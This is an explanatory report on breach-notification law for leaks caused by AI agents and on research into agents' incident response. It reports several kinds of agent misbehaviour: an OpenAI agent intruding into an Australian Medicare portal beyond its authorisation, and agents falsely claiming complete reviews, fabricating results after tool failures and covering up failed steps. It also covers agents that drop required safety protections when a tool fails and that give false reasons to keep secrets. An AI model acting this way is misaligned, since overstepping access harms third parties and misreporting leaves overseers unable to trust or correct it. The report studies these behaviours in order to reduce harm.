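*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* concerned DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. It appeared online in October 1999, and Andrew Bunner was one of many people who republished it. The association that licensed the encryption sued in December and won a preliminary injunction in January 2000. The trial judge worried that if posting a secret online ended its legal protection, thieves would have a reason to post secrets as quickly and widely as possible.

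The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an injunction could be compatible with free speech, but only if the information was still a trade secret. In 2004 the state's Court of Appeal found that the information probably was no longer secret when the injunction was issued, because the program had already spread so widely. Ordering Bunner to take down his copy would not have made it secret again. Whoever first leaks a secret can still owe damages, which partly answers the trial judge's worry.

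Unlike the judge in *Lerma*, the Court of Appeal accepted that information posted online may remain a secret if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors don't generally learn of it. If an agent posts a formula on a little-visited page and the owner has it removed within an hour, the owner may still be able to stop the few people who copied it from using it.

Who reads a disclosure can matter more than how long it stays online. The people who read the pull request from OpenAI's model were competing in the same contest, so OpenAI would have had a hard time persuading a court that the technique was still a secret.

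## Telling regulators and the people affected

If the company in the invented leak to a supplier asked the recipients to delete the file and told no one else, the customer with multiple sclerosis would never learn that 30 strangers had received her diagnosis. Data protection law restricts such secrecy. In the EU, Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to tell a regulator about most leaks of personal data, and Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected about the more dangerous ones.

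The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains both duties in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The guidelines were written before AI agents became widespread, but most of their examples are easy to apply to agents.

### What counts as a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The EDPB counts incidents that arise inside an organisation as well as intrusions from outside. In one of its examples, somebody sends students' data to the wrong mailing list, which has more than 1,000 recipients. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, that is also a personal data breach.

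The information has to concern an identifiable person. In the folder that went to the supplier, the support request clearly qualifies, but the product plan and the API key don't. If a thief used the key to open a customer database, that would be a second and probably much larger breach.

The controller has to keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't need to report. The record covers the facts, the effects and the remedial action. The EDPB recommends adding the reasons for any decision not to notify, since the regulator can ask to see them.

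### When the 72 hours start

The controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it takes longer, it has to give reasons. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, even if it doesn't know whether anyone has read the data. For example, a company that loses an unencrypted USB stick becomes aware when it realises the stick is missing.

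A controller that receives a tip or an alert may take a short time to find out whether a breach has happened, and the 72 hours don't run during that time. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank customer reports receiving somebody else's statement, and the bank finishes its initial investigation within 24 hours. A controller can't extend this stage by ignoring the tip. If it fails to act promptly and the breach turns out to be real, the regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

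The controller doesn't have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This might apply if the data were already public, or if a lost phone was strongly encrypted and the key is safe. Encryption rarely helps after an agent's leak, because an agent usually works with and sends readable text.

The recipient's identity is more likely to help. The EDPB gives the example of data sent by accident to a supplier that the controller often uses. If the controller knows the supplier well enough to expect it to return or destroy the data, it may treat the supplier as "trusted", which can lower the risk enough that no notice is due. A good return-or-destroy clause can therefore affect the duty to notify as well as the harm. The controller can't treat a stranger who downloaded a file from a public page as trusted.

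A notice has to describe the breach, including the approximate numbers of people and records affected, its likely consequences and the measures taken. It also has to give a contact point. If the controller doesn't know all this within 72 hours, it can send what it has and supply the rest in phases. A controller that is unsure whether a breach occurred has little reason to wait, because the EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be one. For example, a company that reports a missing USB stick and later finds it just amends its report.

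Agents tend to repeat their mistakes. One coding agent sent a company's passwords to an AI service in ten separate sessions. Strictly, each breach needs its own notice, but the EDPB accepts a single "bundled" notice for breaches that expose the same type of personal data in the same way over a fairly short period.

Many companies use agents run by an outside vendor. A vendor that handles personal data on a controller's behalf is a processor, and Article 33(2) requires it to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The vendor doesn't have to assess the risk first. The regulation sets no deadline in hours, so the controller should put one in the contract. The EDPB considers the controller aware only once the processor has informed it, so a slow vendor can delay the notice for weeks before the controller's 72 hours begin. If the same fault affects several customers, the vendor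 has to tell each of them.

### A leak on a Monday morning

Suppose the company in the supplier example is based in the EU. EU rules for counting time exclude the hour in which a period begins, so the 72 hours start at the next full hour.

| Time | What happens | Effect under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The agent emails the folder to 30 people at the supplier | The breach occurs |
| Monday 09:02 | The agent writes in its log that the folder may contain customer data | Probably none until somebody ought to have read it |
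| Monday 13:00 | An employee notices the email; the company cancels the API key and asks the supplier to delete the folder | The short investigation begins |
| Monday 13:40 | The employee finds the support request, with the customer's name and diagnosis | The company is aware |
| Monday 14:00 | | The 72 hours start |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The supplier reports that 12 people opened the folder | The company can assess the risk better |
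| Tuesday 12:00 | The company phones the customer | This meets Article 34, if the risk is high |
| Wednesday 16:00 | The company sends the regulator a first report and says that more will follow | This meets Article 33 |
| Thursday 14:00 | | The 72 hours end |
| The next Tuesday | The supplier confirms in writing that it has deleted every copy | The company updates its report |

The company would be taking a considerable risk if it notified no one because it trusts the supplier, and a phone call takes little effort. Twelve people had opened the folder, and the EDPB regards harm as likely when a breach involves health data. It also advises controllers to notify if they are in doubt.

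### Whether an agent's log entry makes its controller aware

In the timeline, the agent recorded the problem at 09:02 and no person knew of it until 13:00. A delay of four hours hardly matters, but a longer one could. For example, the agent might make its entry at 16:30 on a Tuesday and nobody might read it until 09:00 on Friday. If the entry made the company aware, the 72 hours started at 17:00 on Tuesday and only eight are left. If the company became aware only when someone read the entry, it has until the following week.

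No regulator or court appears to have decided the point. The argument for the earlier time is that the log belongs to the company. The GDPR expects controllers to have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB gives log analysers and alerts as examples. If a company could avoid becoming aware of a breach by leaving its logs unread, it would benefit from its own carelessness.

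However, an agent's report of a leak may not be enough to make the company aware of it, because awareness requires reasonable certainty and agents' accounts of their own conduct are often wrong. In the Singapore and Korea tests, the agent that handled a refund wrongly reported that it had revealed nothing. An agent can also report a leak that never happened. The company cannot treat the agent as a processor whose report makes it aware, because a processor has to be a person or an organisation.

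The entry probably works like an alert, which doesn't start the 72 hours but does oblige the company to investigate. A company that leaves it unread for three days risks a finding that it failed to notify in time. Much would depend on how detailed the entry is. A reader learns almost nothing from "Task completed with warnings", whereas an entry that names the file, the patient and the wrong address leaves only a few minutes of checking to do. The company's position would also be weaker if it had assigned the agent to detect leaks but sent the agent's alerts to an inbox that nobody opened.

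Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital is treated as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. It is also treated as knowing whatever its staff and agents know, except for the person who committed the breach. "Agent" here has the legal meaning of someone authorised to act for another, so an AI system probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, the exception might apply when the AI system itself caused the leak. But a hospital that never read the log in which its AI agent recorded leaks would struggle to show reasonable diligence.

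### When the people affected have to hear

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. The EDPB explains that the higher threshold protects people from notification fatigue. The main purpose of the notice is to tell people how to protect themselves.

The controller assesses the risk by considering how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The context can matter more than the type of data. A list of customers who receive regular deliveries is fairly harmless, but a list of those who have paused deliveries for a holiday is useful to burglars. The EDPB also considers how long the effects last, so a leaked fact that stays known counts for more than one that soon goes out of date.

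Under Article 34(3), the controller doesn't have to contact each person if it made the data unintelligible before the leak, typically by encrypting it, or if it has since taken measures that ensure the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. It is also exempt if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, but it then has to inform people in some equally effective way, such as a public announcement.

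The exemption for later measures is much easier to meet when an agent leaks credentials than when it leaks facts. Suppose a clinic's agent posts 500 patients' temporary passwords on a public page. The clinic disables the passwords ten minutes later, and its login records show that nobody used them. The high risk has gone, so the clinic might not have to write to the patients. If the agent had posted their diagnoses and the clinic had removed the page after ten minutes, the exemption would apply only if the clinic could show that nobody had opened or copied the page.

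The EDPB describes these measures as steps taken "immediately following a breach", although the article refers only to subsequent measures. A clinic that disabled the passwords a week later would have a much weaker case for the exemption. The exemption covers only the notice to individuals, so the clinic would still have to consider whether to notify the regulator. The regulator can disagree with the clinic's assessment and order it to tell the patients.

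If a notice is due, the controller should send it directly to each person, separately from newsletters and other messages. A press release or company blog isn't enough on its own. The controller should avoid any channel the breach has compromised. If an agent sends the notices, the company needs to check the address fields, because an email with every recipient in the "cc" line would show each of them who else received it. The EDPB treats such an email as a breach in its own right, and a serious one if it reveals, for example, a psychotherapist's clients.

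### The proposed 96 hours

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator. They would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling individuals (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*).

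The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the higher threshold and the 96-hour deadline. It would replace the Commission's single EU reporting site with an entry point in each member state, where a company could report the same incident under several laws.

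The European Parliament also has to agree. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the package's longer deadline and higher threshold. Regulators receive many notices about minor errors, and each one takes up staff time. The two bodies strongly opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

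The extra day probably matters little. In the Monday example, the deadline would move from 14:00 on Thursday to 14:00 on Friday, and the company would still have to tell the customer without undue delay.

The higher threshold could matter more. The company now has to report the leak to the regulator unless a risk is unlikely, so the regulator can notice that the company has underestimated the danger and order it to tell the customer. If both duties had the same threshold, a company that wrongly decided the risk wasn't high would tell nobody. The regulator would then have to learn of the leak from a complaint, a news report or an inspection of the company's breach records, and the customer couldn't complain about a leak she didn't know about.

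### Other clocks

The same leak can start several legal clocks, which differ in length and in what sets them off.

| Rule | Who has to report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers | Becoming aware | 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| HIPAA | Health care providers and health insurers | Discovery, or the day reasonable diligence would have led to it | 60 days at most to tell patients |
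| US securities rules | Companies listed in the United States | Deciding that the incident is material | Four business days to tell investors |
| California's breach law | Businesses that hold Californians' data | Discovery, or hearing of it from someone else | 30 days to tell the people affected |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Most larger organisations and federal agencies | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | 30 days to assess it, then notice as soon as practicable |
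| India's CERT-In directions | Companies, service providers and government bodies | Noticing the incident, or hearing of it from someone else | Six hours to tell CERT-In |

HIPAA also requires the provider to tell the US health department within the same 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more. The provider can report smaller breaches annually. It doesn't have to notify anyone if it shows, through a risk assessment, a low probability that the data was compromised.

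The securities rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, protects investors, so it can apply to a leaked product plan that contains no personal data. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said an accidental exposure can count as a cybersecurity incident. The four-day disclosure deadline starts only when the company decides the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, but the company must decide without unreasonable delay.

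Australia's law gives the most weight to remedial action. A leak is not a notifiable breach if the organisation acts before it causes serious harm and, as a result, serious harm is no longer likely. A company that recovers a misdirected file before anyone reads it may therefore not have to notify the regulator or the people whose information it contains.

Few rules written for AI cover an ordinary leak. California's law on frontier AI gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but that term mainly covers catastrophic risks and events that kill or injure people. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a leak by a system that screens job applicants might qualify. An agent that answers email would usually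 fall outside the high-risk category, so general breach laws would have to cover its leaks.

### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed an AI agent's advice on an internal technical question. As a result, staff without permission could see company and user data for about two hours, according to press reports.

The GDPR's test is whether unauthorised people could access personal data that the controller was responsible for, so it makes no difference that the agent hadn't opened or sent the data itself. For any data about people in the EU, Meta was the controller and had to record the breach. It also had to notify its lead regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, unless the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk. Meta appears to have run the agent itself, so no outside processor had to report the breach to Meta.

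Meta could argue that the risk was low. The EDPB's examples of trusted recipients include the wrong department of the same organisation. An employer can also question its staff, check its access logs and discipline anyone who misuses what they saw. The argument would be much weaker if Meta found from its logs that somebody had copied the data, or if it had no logs. California's law would probably not have required a notice, since it exempts information that an employee acquires in good faith for the employer's purposes and doesn't misuse.

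### The Medicare portal

In the second case, the agent obtained information from an outside organisation instead of releasing its principal's. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

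The agent got into the server between about 4:00 and 5:00 on 19 June, Australian eastern time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. At 2:42 on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

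The email arrived 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Finding one intrusion among billions of runs could reasonably take weeks. The further month after OpenAI had identified the agency is harder to explain, because OpenAI could have sent a first message saying that details would follow.

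OpenAI had also written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw the email at 14:12 the next day, 35.5 hours after it arrived. They began validating the claim on the Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the problem nine days after the email arrived. A 72-hour limit starting when the email arrived would have expired early on Sunday, before validation began.

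Yet it seems that neither party missed a deadline under data breach law. The agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Australia's scheme covers only personal information, so Services Australia probably had no notifiable breach. OpenAI didn't hold the data on the agency's behalf, so it had no contractor's duty to report either. (Whether the intrusion broke the criminal law is a separate question, which the government asked a taskforce to examine.)

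The outcome could have been much the same under the GDPR if the agent had read patient records in a European portal. The health agency, as controller, would have had 72 hours to notify the regulator, but only from when it learned of the intrusion. OpenAI would have known about the intrusion, but Article 33(2) wouldn't have required it to tell the agency, because it wouldn't have been the agency's processor. The patients could have waited 83 days for a warning without either organisation missing a notification deadline.

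The delay still left the vulnerability open for almost three months to anyone else who found it. Once Services Australia understood the email, it could repair the server, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of the Australian parliament. The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Requiring whoever runs an agent to warn the organisations whose systems it has entered would fill the gap.

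### Organisations that notice nothing

Services Australia hadn't itself detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). CERT-In, India's national agency for handling computer security incidents, said in October 2026 that none of the Indian organisations affected by this kind of access had detected it themselves.

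India's six-hour reporting limit is among the shortest in the world, and its list of reportable incidents includes data leaks and unauthorised access. But the six hours begin only when an organisation notices the incident or hears about it, and until then the limit gives no more protection than one of 60 days. The affected organisations therefore did not have to report to CERT-In until somebody told them what had happened.

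Tighter deadlines won't help much with this kind of incident. Whoever runs the agent usually has the best record of what happened, because they have its tool calls. An organisation that wants to learn of such an intrusion sooner needs better detection of its own and a monitored address where outsiders can report problems.

### What a warning repairs

A notice reduces harm if the person who receives it then does something to protect herself, but it can't undo the disclosure to people who have already read the leaked file. Notification laws can also make companies more careful before a leak happens, because they don't want to have to send notices.

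*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) provides the best-known estimate of the combined effect. American states adopted breach notification laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states still without one, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

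The true effect could be somewhat larger. A company with customers in many states may notify all of them once a single state requires it, which could also reduce identity theft in states without a law. A notice may also prompt victims to file complaints they wouldn't otherwise have filed. On the other hand, states that passed a law early may also have been doing other things to reduce identity theft. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined a later period, from 2005 to 2017, and again found only a slight reduction.

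One reason for the small effect is that few people act on what they learn. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) analysed data from volunteers' home computers and found 63 people with accounts on websites that had announced a breach. Only 33% of them changed their password on the site, 13% within three months. The sample is small, and some of these people may never have received a notice. *"Now I'm a Bit Angry"* (Mayer, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people whose data had been exposed and found that they had been unaware of 74% of the breaches.

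These figures allow a rough estimate of e, the share of harm that a response prevents. If changing a password stops all further misuse, an announcement that leads 13% of users to change theirs within three months has an e of at most about 0.13 for harm after that point. If the website resets every leaked password itself, e is 1 for its own accounts, whether or not users read their email. For a marketplace whose customers' passwords appear online, the EDPB recommends forced resets as well as notices. Users who have the same password on other sites still need the warning, because the marketplace can't reset it there.

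Someone who is told that their Social Security number has leaked can block new credit accounts. There is no comparable step for a leaked diagnosis, and studies that count identity theft and password changes don't measure how much a warning helps the person diagnosed. Once warned, the customer with multiple sclerosis may want to tell her employer herself before a rumour reaches them, or find out from the supplier who opened the folder.

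The customer may also know something about the risk that the company doesn't. For example, her former husband may work at the supplier, which the company considers a trusted business partner, and the two may be in a dispute over custody of their children.

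## What the agent itself can do after a leak

In the invented leak to a supplier, the agent noted at 09:02 that the folder it had just emailed might contain customer data, but the company didn't find out until 13:00. Suppose the agent had alerted an employee at once and the company had responded within minutes. If e stays the same for each item, the residual harm would have been:

API key: 0 × 100 = 0

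product plan: 0.4 × 60 = 24

diagnosis: 0.9 × 60 = 54

The total is 78 units instead of 91, although the customer with multiple sclerosis gains only two of those 13 units.

An agent has a record of its own tool calls and often has permission to close a link or cancel a key, so it could start limiting the damage within seconds. It could also misjudge what it has leaked, or make the leak worse while trying to fix it.

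### How AIR responds to an incident

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe software that builds incident response into an agent's working loop. They call it the first such system for agents based on language models.

Developers write short, three-part rules for AIR. The trigger names a tool, the check describes an incident in plain English, and the remedy lists what to do about it. After each tool use, AIR selects the rules that name that tool. The agent then inspects its surroundings and recent steps to judge whether the described incident has just happened. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools, first containing the incident and then restoring a safe state.

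AIR then ends the original task because the incident has compromised it. Finally, the agent writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to prevent a repeat. AIR checks the agent's later plans against its guardrails and blocks any plan that matches one before the agent can act on it.

In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file, /etc/passwd, into a temporary folder inside the project. This triggers a rule that checks for sensitive files in unprotected folders. The agent finds the copy, deletes it and confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed there. It then writes a guardrail against plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

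Few leaks are this easy to repair. On a modern Linux computer, /etc/passwd lists the accounts but not their passwords, and in the example the only copy stayed on the machine. If the temporary folder had been synchronising with a shared drive, the agent could have deleted its copy, found the folder clean and missed the copies elsewhere. The guardrail is also narrow and wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the file directly from the system folder. Neither rule has the agent tell the user what happened, though a developer could add that to the remedy.

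### What AIR's success rates cover

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5. One was a code agent, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one operated a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing test collections, left out the tasks in which no incident occurred, and judged by hand whether each response was adequate. They report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, remedying them and preventing repeats.

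The code agent's tasks fell into 25 categories, four of which involved exposing confidential files. The last row adds up all 25.

| What the agent did | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sensitive files | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Posted sensitive files online | 25 | 25 | Not applicable | 25 |
| Listed sensitive files | 22 | 22 | Not applicable | 22 |
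| Read sensitive files | 21 | 21 | Not applicable | 21 |
| All 25 categories | 567 | 542 | 122 | 535 |

Xiao and colleagues mark remediation as not applicable in 18 of the 25 categories because they consider those incidents irreversible. The agent remedied all 122 incidents in the other seven categories, which is 100% of the incidents they scored but only 22% of all 567. In the four categories in the table, the agent remedied 14 of 82 incidents, or 17%.

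The headline rate excludes irreversible incidents, and so omits most of the incidents for which e is low. This is fair when comparing response systems, since no software can make people forget a file they have read. But a company that took the rate as its chance of repairing an agent's leak would be far too optimistic.

The exclusion also leaves out some possible repairs. After posting a file online, an agent could take down the post, revoke any password in the file and tell the owner. The study doesn't measure how well agents do this. Several of the other excluded categories are programming errors, such as a badly chosen random seed, which the agent could have fixed by rewriting the code.

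The detection rate of 96% also deserves some caution because the researchers wrote the rules from the test collections' own descriptions of each risk, so they knew what would go wrong. A company would have to foresee that its agent might send minutes to a supplier before it could write a rule to catch that. In one category, AIR reportedly prevented repeats of 25 incidents but detected only 19, which is odd because it writes a guardrail after detecting an incident.

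AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, though the browser agent completed only eight of its 35. The paper reports no false-alarm test for the code agent, the one that handles files.

With AIR, the code agent took about 7 seconds to recognise an incident and 10.5 seconds to respond, so it finished within 18 seconds of the tool call. That may still be too slow for an email, which can reach the recipient's server sooner. Writing the guardrail took another 49 seconds. The checks also added about 40% to the time for safe household and browser tasks.

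### Remedies written in advance

Writing rules for every risk takes time, so Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write them from a description of the agent, three sample rules and examples of risky tasks. With these rules, the code agent detected 85% of its incidents. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in a microwave that would miss other metal objects. Others included impossible remedies, such as restoring a file the agent had permanently deleted.

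The equivalent after a leak would be a rule requiring the agent to remove an email from a stranger's inbox. The agent can't do this, and it may try something else and report success. The researchers recommend having a person check and correct rules a model writes.

In an appendix test, the researchers removed the written remedy from each rule and left the agent to devise its own. The share of incidents remedied fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent, and responses took about 30% longer. The browser agent's true drop may be smaller, because the 98% covers only the 44 incidents it detected, of which it remedied 43. Its rate for all 47 incidents was 91%. The household agent's 92% is also below the 95% remediation rate stated in the paper's introduction for all three settings.

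The comparison left out the code agent because so many of its incidents were irreversible. The results still support writing a plan before a leak happens, since an agent that has just made a mistake may be poor at working out how to undo it.

The researchers also ran the same 100 code-agent tasks three times, keeping the guardrails from each round for the next. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Because the tasks did not change, the result shows that guardrails can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent new ones.

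### Whether agents report their own mistakes

If an agent can't repair a leak, it can still help by reporting it accurately. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether agents tell their users about leaks, but in studies of other kinds of mistake, agents were rarely candid.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review large sets of files and explain what they had covered. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. It admitted this in only 152 of those runs (20%), and in most of the rest it falsely claimed a complete review. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59.

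In file reviews, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Listing every credential in a leaked folder is also a file review. If the agent falsely claims to have checked the whole folder, a responder who relies on its list may leave a leaked key active.

Agents' reports on ordinary work also often contain errors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, the agent had most often overstated its success.

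*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, some of which involved leaked secrets. Among the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and made false statements in 11%. These figures can't show how agents usually behave, because people are more likely to post about dramatic failures.

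Users won't ask an agent to undo a mistake they don't know about, and being able to undo an action doesn't seem to make agents more forthcoming. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to act on a record, such as a flight reservation under a certain name. The search tool showed one matching record but reported two matches. In one test, the researchers told 13 older agents that they could reverse the action. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

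*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents often recognised security flaws in their own code when asked to review it, but rarely mentioned them unprompted in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of unprompted mentions, at 11.8%, and GPT-6 Astra never gave a warning. Much of the problem is therefore that agents don't look for faults or don't volunteer what they find, which is a reason to use AIR's method of asking the agent a specific question after each tool call.

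Clear error messages help as well. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed invented a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response included an explicit statement that it had failed. Giving the agents a one-sentence instruction on how to report a failure cut the rate roughly tenfold. A tool for requesting a page's removal should therefore return an explicit error if the host refuses, instead of an empty reply that the agent could mistake for success.

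A principal can use both findings by having the agent answer set questions after every outgoing message: what it sent, to whom, and whether any of it was confidential. Someone still has to check the answers against the tool-call record. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes cases in which an agent covered up a failed step by creating a report and then analysing it as if it were a real source. A file the agent wrote is therefore weak evidence that a repair succeeded.

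The agent should also keep its logs, because the first count of leaked items may be far too low. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that after attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by decoding the data the way the attackers had. An agent that tidies up its workspace after a leak may delete the only material that would allow a recount.

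### Protections lost during recovery

When a tool fails, an agent may look for another way to finish the task and skip a safety step. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models and 12 tasks by making a protective tool, such as a scanner, fail temporarily. In one task, the agent had to scan a report for sensitive information and confirm its authorisation before uploading it.

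After these targeted failures, agents went ahead without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16.5%. When the researchers caused failures at random, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so a principal who looked only at the result would not have noticed the missing protection.

Most of the models were old, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and they often ignored protections even when nothing failed. Agents lost a required protection in a third of the runs without a failure. A newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 2026, also dropped a protection in 7 of 36 runs when the tool could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in the main test.

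Ma and colleagues studied failed tools rather than leaks, but responding to a leak can also make tools fail. A company that revokes a leaked key also cuts off every agent that uses it. One of those agents might then find a more powerful key in a configuration file and use that instead. If the company takes a file scanner offline to investigate, another agent might upload its files unscanned. A responder should therefore pause the agents that depend on a service before disabling it.

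Telling the agents about the failure isn't enough, because in 68 runs they planned to continue even after receiving verified notice that a protection was missing. The researchers had more success with a program outside the model that blocked each sensitive action until the required conditions were met. They recorded no lost protections in 576 runs with this program, compared with 97 in 288 runs without it.

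When the protective tool failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks if the program just blocked the model, but 21 of 33 if the program also guided it towards a permitted alternative.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating a language model as an untrusted source of code, whose output other software must check before running it. The commands an agent issues to repair a leak should go through the same kind of check. For example, the agent can specify the wrong file when it tries to delete a leaked one.

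### How a repair can leak the secret again

Suppose the agent in the supplier example tries to recall its email. It writes to all 30 recipients, asking them to delete the folder because it contains a named customer's multiple sclerosis diagnosis. Some of them hadn't opened the folder, but now the diagnosis appears in the message preview on their phones. If two of the addresses forward to an assistant, the assistants see it too.

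A recall message can also lead a recipient to ask what was in the folder, and the agent then has to refuse, reveal something or invent a reason. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) put agents under similar pressure by having them assign work in a simulated company's Slack. Two employees had privately told colleagues that they wanted to avoid a man called Bob because he had harassed them, but one of the two had to join his project. A colleague's agent then asked the two employees' agents to explain which project their users wanted. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents using open-weight models revealed that their user was avoiding Bob. The share fell to 29% with a general instruction to keep private matters private and to 1% with a strong and specific one.

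Agents may mislead people to keep a secret. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their user away from Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as a supposed scheduling conflict. A false statement to someone who received a confidential file could damage the trust the company needs to get the file back, so it is safer for a person to handle the replies.

Searching for copies of the leaked file is also risky, because an agent might type the line with the customer's name and diagnosis into a public search engine. It should instead search for a distinctive but harmless line, such as an unusual heading. To avoid further disclosure, an agent also shouldn't paste a leaked password into a support ticket or upload the file to a website that offers to scan it for secrets.

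An agent can avoid most of these errors by identifying the leaked item without repeating it. A message can refer to "the attachment sent at 09:00", which means nothing to anyone who didn't receive it. The agent also needs to check the subject line, since "Re: MS diagnosis" would reveal the diagnosis even if the body didn't. The software can take the recipients' addresses from the record of the original email, so the agent doesn't have to type or guess them.

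### What an agent should do without asking

The agent should be free to take steps that limit the leak and a person can easily reverse. It needs approval for steps that could interrupt other people's work, destroy evidence or send information to anyone new.

| Action | Without approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task and hold unsent messages | Yes | A person can restart the task later |
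| Close a sharing link the agent opened | Yes | This restores the earlier setting and usually keeps the access history |
| Save the logs in restricted storage | Yes | Responders need them to establish what happened |
| Report the leak to the principal | Yes | Only the principal can take many of the next steps |
| Draft notices and removal requests | Yes, but not send them | A person can correct the draft |
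| Revoke a key that only this task uses | Yes, if the principal has allowed it in advance | Little else depends on the key |
| Delete posted files or messages | No | Deletion can destroy the record of who read them |
| Rotate a production key | No | Other programs may stop working |
| Contact recipients, hosts or regulators | No | The message may disclose more or have legal effects |

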